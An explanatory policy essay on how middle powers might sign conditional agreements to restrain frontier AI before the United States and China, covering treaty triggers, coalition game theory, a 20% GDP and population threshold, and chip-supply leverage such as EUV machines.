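# Middle powers and coalitions of willing states signing AI restraint before the United States and China

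## Why smaller AI states would sign before the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers and governments have proposed that other states agree among themselves to limit it without waiting for these two countries, often through agreements whose main duties start only once enough states have joined. Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and others took early steps in that direction during 2026, mostly declarations.

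The case for smaller states signing first is that they are exposed to AI built mostly in the United States and China. AI agents have already tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments, and they can reach a computer network in Norway as easily as one in the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, holds that the important risks fall on all of humanity, and expects states that sign a limit to press the others to sign for that reason. But smaller states have hardly any AI developers of their own, so they cannot remove the danger by stopping them.

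Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Hosting a data centre does not give a country control of it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, finds that only 32 countries host the kind of data centre that advanced AI development needs, and that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

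Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the gap in frontier models is probably wider. Dror Poleg charts the same underlying database by training compute and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

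Investment is the one measure on which the rest of the world looks less negligible. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites Stanford's estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was close to $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Tech Jack Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* puts the world total at $344.7 billion. If that is right, all other countries together invested about $46 billion, several times China's recorded private investment, though it was spread across many national projects.

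Events in June 2026 showed how US allies depend on American AI developers. Anthropic, an American developer, had just extended access to its most advanced model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. US allies had no say in either decision.

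### Who counts as a middle power

In AI, a middle power is a state that cannot match the great powers but has enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect what they do. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the general term to the sixteenth-century diplomat Giovanni Botero and notes that Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after 1945 to claim a role for their countries at the United Nations. He finds no agreed definition, threshold or list, and governments can more or less declare themselves middle powers.

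Most of the G20 could qualify as middle powers, but some would rather not be called that. India sees itself as a future great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging", and France and Britain hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Even Canada's status is contested. The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, argues that Canada is emerging as a "principal power". Going by G20 membership would also exclude Taiwan and Singapore and count the Netherlands only through the EU, although all three matter more to the AI supply chain than several G20 members do. This is a good reason to define the group by leverage over AI rather than general rank.

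Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), made the best-known argument for such states acting together in *Davos 2026*, a speech to the World Economic Forum on 20 January. He said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness, and that middle powers end up competing to be the most accommodating. He also argued that sharing the cost of self-sufficiency is cheaper than each country building its own. He proposed "variable geometry", meaning a different coalition for each issue, made up of whichever states share enough ground on it, and gave Ukraine and critical minerals as examples. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest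 data centres.

Carney listed AI among the investments his government was speeding up and did not propose limits on it. His bargaining logic still applies to restraint, as does his condition that countries earn the right to principled stands by first making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called the speech by far the best statement of the middle-power position from a Western head of government, though its headline also called for more honesty. Patrick has a more specific reservation, that neither the European allies nor Australia, Canada, Japan or South Korea want to endanger their security ties with the United States. He expects different subsets of states to work together on different issues rather than form a united front.

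### Restraint as a scale

AI restraint means any agreed limit on developing or releasing frontier AI, and some limits are much more burdensome than others. Incident reporting is a light one, requiring developers to tell a government when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Britain was considering such a law in October 2026, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

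Testing before release is a larger commitment. Under the Paris call for AI safety and security, ten companies pledged to accept some independent testing of their models and to give early warnings, alongside the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September 2026 for such tests to be made compulsory by law.

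Capability thresholds, above which stricter rules apply, come further up. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so many proposals use training compute instead, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals. Miotti and Wasil would let only an international consortium train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues set thresholds by judged risk instead, and would prohibit development past an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. Finke points out that a compute cap alone would slow progress but not pause it, because better training data and algorithms keep improving models below the cap.

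The strictest option is to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work) while leaving today's safe applications in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such a halt. It would restrict research as well as the size of training runs, which partly answers Finke's point.

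The number of states a proposal needs depends largely on where it sits on this scale. One government can demand incident reports from any company that sells within its borders, but a halt achieves very little unless the states that would otherwise build what it prohibits take part.

### Building together and holding back together

Many middle-power proposals are for a capability club, in which states pool money, chips and researchers to build AI of their own, and have nothing to do with restraint. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, suggests that the EU start one with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, sharing research programmes and access to each other's supercomputers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a frontier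 partnership of "bridge powers" and cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. Brookings proposes a more modest effort, concentrated on AI for robots, factories, hospitals and power grids, but still expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars, while the likeliest European and national funds reach tens of billions.

In early 2026, ECFR thought most middle powers had little interest in governing AI, so it advised starting with development. The declarations later that year suggest that interest had grown somewhat, at least in what governments were willing to say.

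Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in the autumn of 2026 for coalitions of like-minded countries to both build AI and govern it, Chatham House reports. One reason to combine the two is that a state which relies wholly on foreign models is poorly placed to demand anything of their makers, who can withdraw them. Another is that a single institution can do both. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, from the NUS Asia Research Institute, describes a "CERN model" that puts pooled funding and common oversight of risky technology under one treaty. The joint laboratories proposed by Bilge and by Miotti and Wasil go further by making the shared project the only lawful place for the most powerful training runs. Without such a rule, building AI conflicts with governing it, because a coalition that reached the frontier would be another competitor there and its members would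 stand to lose money from a cap.

### Waiting, signing outright, or signing on condition

Suppose ten households share a private road full of potholes. Nobody wants to pay for resurfacing unless the neighbours pay too. So they pass round a pledge to pay £800 each, which binds only once eight households have signed. The first household to sign owes nothing until the eighth does. The remaining two can still refuse and use the new surface without paying, which economists call free-riding.

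A conditional agreement between states has the same structure. Some or all of its duties bind only once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met, such as a given number of other states joining. The road comparison is importantly limited because the two households that refuse are like any other, whereas the United States and China, the two states most likely to refuse, do most AI development.

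MIRI's proposal would instead begin with the great powers. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the full text starts with transparency and confidence-building before moving to a halt. If it worked, it would cover about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, going by Epoch AI's figures. The problem is delay, since neither government had joined the Paris call when Canada announced its signature. In the meantime, some other states move closer to one side. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

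States that sign unconditionally can start at once. That may be enough for reporting and testing, because the duties can apply to any product on the signatories' markets, wherever its developer is based. An unconditional cap or halt looks much worse. By Stanford's count, a ban covering every state except the United States and China would have affected roughly one in ten of the notable models of 2025, and most of those were Korean. Korean developers would have had to stop immediately while their American and Chinese competitors continued.

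The conditional route is meant to let states commit early but postpone the burden of restraint. Amadori and colleagues propose its most ambitious version in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. They argue that middle powers cannot compete seriously in a race to superintelligence, and that none can persuade a superpower to stop by acting alone. They conclude that most middle powers share an interest in jointly deterring anyone, including superpowers, from building it. An agreement can also be partly conditional, with reporting and testing binding from the first day and heavier limits taking effect only when a trigger is met.

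### What each state brings

A coalition's weight depends on what its members hold, and they hold quite different things.

| State | Main asset | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI security expertise, including testing, and the 2027 G20 presidency | Chatham House |
| European Union | A market large enough to change how US companies behave | Brookings |
| Netherlands | Chip-printing machines from ASML | Brookings, on Europe's lithography |
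| Canada | Critical minerals and energy | Carney |
| Singapore | Among the most AI researchers per head | Stanford HAI |
| Japan | Chip materials and precision engineering | Brookings |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory chips | Brookings |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of almost every leading AI chip | Stanford HAI |

Half of the table covers the chip supply chain, and analysts disagree about how middle powers can use their place in it. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that holding a chokepoint, a step that very few suppliers can perform, is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Brookings warns against using such positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Even Winter-Levy and colleagues focus mainly on keeping access to American models. Using a chokepoint to make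 the United States slow down would be far more hostile, and it is not clear that South Korea or Taiwan, which rely on the United States for their security, would try it.

### What signing first is supposed to gain

Advocates mention bargaining power more than any other gain. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary that PYMNTS summarised in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to require testing before release and independent audits for entry to their combined markets. This would put pressure on companies directly, without going through their governments. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed the conduct of large American firms, but calls regulation without any capability behind it "dependence management".

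Signatory states also hope to learn more about the AI systems they are exposed to. The Paris call commits its signatories to disclose what frontier models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. Without such disclosure, a government outside the United States and China may hear of a dangerous capability only after somebody has used it. The great powers' absence matters less here because Anthropic and OpenAI signed even though Washington did not. However, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit notes that it is still unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

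The third claim is that early signers would influence whatever the great powers eventually accept, because later negotiators start from the text that already exists. Patrick offers two precedents for small groups setting wider rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began as a G7 initiative. It now has forty members, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have endorsed its standards. In January 2021, a coalition led by France and Costa Rica set out to protect 30% of the planet's land and sea, and within two years the parties to the UN biodiversity convention had adopted the same target. The Task Force is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States belonged to the G7 from the start. The biodiversity case is a closer parallel, but a conservation target does not require states to give up a technology they regard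 as decisive for their security.

Last, a signed agreement would be ready if a serious accident suddenly made governments willing to act. Some of its terms would take a long time to negotiate. MIRI's proposal, for instance, would keep restrictions in place until conditions for safe development exist. MIRI suggests these might include a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what their designers intend, but leaves the exact terms open. Diplomats could argue over such a clause for months before an emergency but would have only days during one. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common agenda and clear red lines to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, which would at least produce a draft. That draft might not fit the emergency that actually arrives. A text built around training compute would be of little use if the accident came from a small model that someone had already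 released.

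## How a conditional agreement takes effect

A signature on a treaty creates few duties by itself. A treaty normally binds only the states that have ratified it, and only after it has entered into force under its own terms. Until then, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, obliges a signatory only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is vague, and states rarely enforce it. Drafters of a conditional agreement on AI therefore need a legal way to make some duties bind immediately while delaying the more burdensome ones.

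### Duties that bind at once and duties that wait

A conditional agreement can take effect in stages if the treaty sets two thresholds. A handful of ratifications brings it into force with its light duties, and a later article applies the cap or halt once a much higher threshold is met. States can also apply an agreement provisionally, which means carrying it out before it is formally in force. One agreement between European states, published by the UK government, applies provisionally from the day of signature but enters into force only when the last signatory has finished its domestic procedures.

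Even a low threshold can take years to reach. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights needs only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU ratified it in May 2026. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, shows that most other signatories had not yet ratified it.

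The duties best suited to starting early are reporting serious incidents and building inspection capacity: hiring people who can test models, keeping a register of large chip clusters, and passing laws that let inspectors into data centres. These duties cost little compared with a halt, and they benefit a government even if no other joins. They also take time to set up, so if a coalition waited for its trigger before training inspectors, nobody would be able to check its cap when it began. The High Seas treaty, which covers marine life outside national waters, shows how states can use the waiting period. According to IISD, the treaty's preparatory commission met in April and August 2025 and scheduled a third session for March 2026 to prepare for the treaty's entry into force and the first conference of its parties.

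The duties that take effect only after the trigger are those that would make signatories lose money or position: caps on training compute, a halt, and restrictions on trade with outsiders. Drafters still have to define these duties fully in advance, because companies need to know what they will have to stop doing. Drafters also have to choose how long after the trigger the duties begin. The delay was ninety days under the Kyoto Protocol and thirty under the Paris Agreement. The choice is difficult for AI because a large training run can last for months. A long delay would let developers rush to start runs before the cap applied, while a short one would force them to abandon runs that were legal when they began.

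### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a set number of ratifications. The High Seas treaty needed sixty. Palau, which has fewer than 20,000 people, was the first to ratify, in January 2024, and counted for as much as any other state. Sierra Leone and Morocco became the sixtieth and sixty-first in September 2025, by which time 145 states had signed. This kind of trigger is easy to check, and no single state can block it. But sixty states with no AI developers could satisfy it and bring into force a cap that restrains nobody.

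A conditional agreement can give more weight to the states that matter most by requiring its parties to account for a set share of some total. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, combined a share with a count. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 55 parties had to ratify, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries counted towards the 55 parties but not towards the 55%.

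The United States produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%, according to the Sun Journal. When President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the other industrialised countries accounted for at most 64%, or 47% without Russia. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russian ratification as "vital" after that. Russia could now block the protocol because the United States had already refused to join, and it used that leverage. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin said the same day that this would help Kyoto's chances in Moscow. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

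The Paris Agreement had a very similar rule, requiring ratification by 55 parties that produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it took less than a year to enter into force. It met the threshold for parties first. On 21 September 2016 the UN (2016) announced that 60 countries had ratified, but they produced only about 47.5% of emissions. Two weeks later the EU and several of its members joined, bringing the total to 74 parties and 58.82% of emissions, according to WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle*. The agreement entered into force on 4 November.

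The Paris Agreement is a misleading precedent for a coalition that plans to act before the United States and China. Both countries ratified it in early September 2016, and together they accounted for about 38% of emissions on the treaty's own figures. Without them, the agreement could have reached its 55% threshold only if countries producing almost nine-tenths of the remaining 62% had ratified.

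A threshold based on the share of AI compute would be harder still to reach. By Epoch AI's figures, any threshold above 28% would give the United States a veto, and the highest share possible without either the United States or China is 18%. Drafters could instead measure the share within a smaller group, as the Kyoto Protocol did. Requiring, for instance, half of all the compute outside the United States and China would at least bring in the states that have AI capacity to restrain.

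Requiring ratification by every state on a named list offers the most assurance but carries the greatest risk of deadlock. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, enters into force only after all 44 listed states ratify it. Its negotiators chose states that had nuclear power or research reactors so that the list would include every state able to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine states can keep the treaty from entering into force, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened.

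If an AI agreement could take effect only after the United States and China joined, the coalition would have to wait for them, which it exists to avoid. The agreement could instead require the main chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) to join. The coalition would then be sure to have some leverage when its duties began, but each supplier could block the agreement from taking effect, and the United States and China would know exactly which states to pressure.

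The remaining kind of condition depends on what a rival does. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited British, French and American battleships to 35,000 tons, with an escalator clause that released the three countries from the limit if a state outside the treaty built larger ones. Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations, refused in 1938 to say how big its new battleships were, and the three governments treated the refusal as grounds to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact secretly building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

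Under a conduct trigger for AI, members could begin a halt once American and Chinese developers had stopped their largest training runs, or begin joint penalties once anyone crossed a stated capability level. This keeps the coalition focused on the actual danger better than any count does, but it is hard to verify because a training run is easier to hide than a battleship. The naval case suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat a refusal to disclose as crossing the threshold.

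### Who decides that the trigger has been met

Most treaties leave this to a depositary, the office or government that collects the ratifications. When the WTO's agreement on fisheries subsidies entered into force in September 2025, the WTO's director-general signed the depositary notification and handed it to the chair of the General Council, according to Flora IP's *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force* (2025). The depositary for the Paris Agreement is the UN Secretary-General. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the UN climate secretariat's status page, refers readers to the depositary for authoritative information, but the secretariat also kept a running tally of parties and their emissions, which it cited in *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force*.

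This kind of trigger works because there is hardly anything to decide about whether it has been met. Kyoto used emissions from 1990, and Paris used the figures that governments had reported by the day of its adoption, so nobody could argue about the total later. An agreement with a trigger based on GDP should likewise specify the year, the source and the exchange rates, since poorer countries make up a much larger share of the total when GDP is adjusted for local prices.

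The agreement should also settle how to count the EU. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the EU's ratification did not count in addition to those of its member states. Taiwan is harder to include because the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, does not accept its ratifications. A coalition that wanted to include Taiwan would need another depositary and perhaps a formula like the WTO's, which admits it as a "separate customs territory".

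A conduct trigger requires someone to judge whether the condition has been met. A depositary has no power to investigate whether a company trained a forbidden model, and the best evidence may come from intelligence agencies that will not share it widely. The members could vote, but a member that feared retaliation would have good reason to find the evidence insufficient. A standing technical panel would be less exposed to that pressure. Its finding could take effect automatically unless a large majority of members voted to overturn it, so no single government would have to accuse a great power.

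Drafters also tend to forget that members may leave after the trigger has been met. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership drops below the number needed for it to take effect. This rule did little harm to the Paris Agreement when the United States left, because each country sets its own target. Under an AI cap, the remaining members could be bound to restraint that no longer achieved anything. A clause suspending the heavy duties whenever participation fell below the threshold would fix this and give members more reason to stay.

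### If the trigger is never met

The test-ban treaty shows what a conditional agreement can do before it takes effect. Its preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Most nuclear states also stopped testing, although they did so under their own moratoriums and might have stopped without the treaty. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. The ratifying states have met about every two years since 1999 to press the others to ratify, but they cannot remove a state from the list of those whose ratification is required.

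An AI agreement could avoid this by including a fallback. Under the European agreement published by the UK government, if the agreement is not in force after two years, the states that have finished their procedures may agree unanimously to open it to other European states. Drafters could also have the threshold fall by a set amount each year, or have the agreement expire. The WTO's fisheries agreement ends four years after it enters into force unless members have adopted fuller rules by then or decide otherwise. An expiry date puts some pressure on undecided governments, but it would also void a text that might be useful later.

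There is some historical evidence that a text prepared in advance is useful in a crisis. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In July 1963 the three governments agreed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in only ten days of talks in Moscow, largely on the basis of that draft. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took five months to adopt a binding convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. They too could start from an existing text, the guidelines the agency had issued the year before.

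In both cases the prepared text was only a draft or a set of guidelines. A signed and ratified agreement would be further along, since parliaments would already have approved it. But the great powers wrote the 1962 draft themselves, and the United States and China might see a text that middle powers drafted without them as someone else's terms, even in an emergency.

A conditional agreement doesn't need every detail settled in advance. MIRI wrote its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for governments that come to recognise the danger, and presents it as an illustration that they would still negotiate. MIRI also expects those governments to settle much of the detail outside the treaty, as parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when each agreed its inspection arrangements separately with the IAEA. Leaving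 details for later makes a dormant text easier to write, but it can delay inspections. North Korea joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1985 and did not bring an inspection agreement into force until 1992.

### Why states would honour the agreement, and why others would stay out

No court can force a sovereign state to remain in a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) therefore studied agreements that would survive on self-interest alone, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

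In a simple model with ten identical states, a state that accepts restraint loses 10 units and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that accepts restraint alone has a net loss of 7, so no state goes first. If *k* states accept restraint together, each of them gets 3*k* − 10, which is −1 with three members, 2 with four, and 20 with all ten. A coalition therefore benefits its members only if it has at least four.

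If the trigger is four and four states have signed, each member gets 2 (3 × 4 − 10). If one left, the agreement would lapse and that state would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state would get 5 by joining (3 × 5 − 10) but gets 12 by staying out (3 × 4), so the remaining six states stay out. All ten states benefit from the coalition, but each would prefer to be outside it because outsiders gain more than members.

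A higher trigger makes more states indispensable:

| Trigger | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 7 states | 11 | 21 | 140 |
| 10 states | 20 | (none) | 200 |

If the agreement takes effect only when all ten states join, none can free-ride, because any refusal stops it from taking effect. But this also lets one stubborn or badly governed state deprive the others of all the agreement's benefits.

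A less obvious problem with high triggers is that the threat not to go ahead without enough signatories may be a bluff. Suppose nine states sign and the tenth refuses. The nine would still get 17 each by going ahead, so they would gain from amending the treaty to allow it. If the tenth state foresees this, it expects 27 from refusing and only 20 from joining. A trigger of four doesn't have this problem, because three states that went ahead would each lose 1. Unless the states can commit to a higher trigger, they are left with a coalition of four, the smallest that benefits its members.

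Barrett's most discouraging result is that coalitions achieve a smaller share of the possible gains as cooperation becomes more valuable. If each state's restraint gave everyone 6 instead of 3, two states would be enough to make a coalition worthwhile, and the other eight would stay out. The ten would collect 100 of a possible 500, or a fifth, compared with 80 of a possible 200, or two fifths, before.

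Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) are more hopeful in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*. They add a stage in which states agree on a minimum participation rule before deciding whether to sign. The rule sets a trigger, the number of states that must join for the treaty to take effect. They find that self-interested states will often adopt such a rule because it deters free-riding, though the rule need not require every state to join. In the ten-state example, a state that does not yet know whether it will end up inside or outside the treaty can expect an average of 8 from a trigger of four and 20 from a trigger of ten, so it prefers the higher trigger.

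The argument depends on the rule holding after someone refuses. Real treaties partly protect the rule, because changing the threshold means reopening a text that parliaments have already approved. The Kyoto parties waited for Russia to ratify rather than lower the 55% emissions threshold.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Jobst Heitzig and co-authors, 2023) proposes letting each state set its own condition. The idea comes from an American compact whose member states will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once they together hold a majority of electoral votes. Suppose that four of the ten states will restrain if at least four do so in total, three more if at least seven do, and the last three only if all ten do. When everyone signs, every condition is met and all ten restrain. If one of the last three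 refuses, the other two drop out, but the remaining seven still restrain and get 11 each, whereas they would have got nothing if the agreement had required all ten to sign.

Softening the effect of a refusal also gives a state a reason to refuse. The state that refused now gets 21, one more than if it had joined. If the middle three had required eight states instead of seven, a refusal would have shrunk the group to four and left the refuser with 12, so it would have signed. Conditions that are too lenient encourage free-riding, and drafters can identify them only if they know roughly what each state stands to gain.

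### Where AI departs from the model

Unlike the ten identical states, real states differ in how much they would give up and how much danger their signatures would remove. Iceland has no frontier developer, so by accepting a cap it gives up almost nothing and removes almost no danger. South Korea has developers of its own and would give up something substantial. If the trigger counts both signatures equally, the states that give up least sign first and can bring the agreement into force before any state with frontier developers has joined. They could compensate the states that give up more, but the states would first have to agree on an estimate of the losses.

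The model also assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions work roughly this way, but if a single outsider can build a superintelligence that harms everyone, restraint by the other nine may be worth very little. Suppose that all ten states get 30 if everyone restrains and nothing otherwise. If a coalition set its trigger at four, each member would then lose 10 for no benefit. The free-riding problem would disappear, because once nine had joined, the tenth would gain 20 by joining too. The obstacle to signing would instead be doubt about whether all the others would comply. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses such "weakest link" problems and uses smallpox eradication as the model case, since the virus had to disappear from every country, and eventually did. The comparison with AI is limited, because no government expected to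 grow rich or powerful by keeping smallpox.

AI probably lies somewhere between these two versions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, because it could then detect and deter AI development outside the coalition. If so, some incomplete coalitions would be effective, and a coalition's value would depend on which states are in it and hardly at all on how many.

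Outsiders may also gain more than they do in the model. In the example, they gain only the safety that members provide. In an AI race, a state that carries on while its competitors stop could also gain customers and military advantage at their expense, so the gain from staying out would grow with each new member.

Restraint may be easier to achieve than these calculations suggest, because they all treat it as a sacrifice. Critics of a moratorium do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses their argument and repeats an example from the American Enterprise Institute. Soon after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a superintelligence roadmap with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper uses game theory to question whether pausing is against a state's interest. If a government believed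 that its own project would probably escape its control, stopping would be worth more than 10 to it and it would stop alone. The outcome then depends on what governments believe about the risk, and the Alibaba plan suggests that at least one large developer was not much worried in late 2025.

### Testing the 20% trigger

Amadori and colleagues propose an agreement that would restrict AI trade with outsiders and penalise dangerous development, but only once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. They think this threshold is high enough to put pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without either superpower's help. Until then, members could show each other that they were willing to act, without provoking anyone or making large sacrifices for a coalition too weak to succeed.

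Nobody has signed that agreement, but some governments have recently shown interest. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the text of the September appeal for compulsory testing, which 22 leaders signed. Two of them are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so they come from 20 countries, although Stanciuc reported 21. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

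On rounded World Bank figures for 2024, these 20 countries have a combined GDP of about $16.8 trillion, out of a world total of $111 trillion, and about 490 million of the world's 8.14 billion people. The table adds other states to this group. All shares are approximate, and GDP is measured at market exchange rates.

| Coalition | World GDP | World population | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries | 15% | 6% | No |
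| The 20 and the other 19 EU members | 24% | 9.5% | No |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | 33% | 12.5% | No |
| The 20 and India | 19% | 24% | No, narrowly |
| The 20, the rest of the EU and India | 28% | 27% | Yes |
| The 20, the rest of the EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 28% | 21.5% | Yes |

The GDP condition is the easier of the two to meet. The coalition would pass 20% if the remaining EU members joined, or if Britain and Japan joined instead. If the text measured GDP by purchasing power, the 20 countries would have only about 12%. Adding the rest of the EU would bring them to roughly 20%, but rounded figures can't show whether they would reach the threshold.

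The coalition is much further from the population threshold. Even with the whole EU, it would be about 860 million people short, and rich middle powers have too few people to make up the difference. The follow-up meeting on the Call drew leaders from 31 countries, including Romania, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. If that meant eleven new countries had joined the original 20, each with Romania's population of about 19 million, the group's share of the world's population would still rise only from 6% to under 9%.

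India could close the gap alone. Without India, the United States or China, even a coalition that included the whole EU would need at least four more countries, and the four in the table are the most populous available. India would therefore be in a position similar to Russia's under Kyoto, and could ask for a lot in return for joining, such as investment or access to advanced models. Its position would be somewhat weaker than Russia's because the coalition could recruit Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil instead, though recruiting all four would be harder than satisfying one government.

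Population and GDP are also probably the wrong quantities to measure. Population may give an agreement legitimacy, and GDP measures the size of the market that members could close to outsiders, but neither measures a state's place in the AI supply chain. The Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's people and 1% of its GDP, but its company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. India, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Brazil, Canada and Australia would together pass both thresholds. They could trigger the agreement without ASML's machines, Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory chips, and would then have burdensome duties to each other without much of the leverage those duties depend on.

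## Withholding chip equipment and other supplies

Middle powers have few AI developers to restrain, but some supply things that American and Chinese developers can't do without, the most important of which are used to make AI chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of companies supply the EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory they need. Most of those companies are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their governments could slow the growth of AI compute by refusing export licences, though how soon and for how long depends on what they withhold.

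### From an EUV machine to a trained model

AI chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. A factory builds the circuits in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths of light print smaller features. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, usually with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's machines produce EUV light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The machines steer the light with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it.

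ASML has no competitor in EUV, but it relies on suppliers that are just as hard to replace. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, developed the light source. Japanese chemical companies make most of the photoresist, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it for EUV printing.

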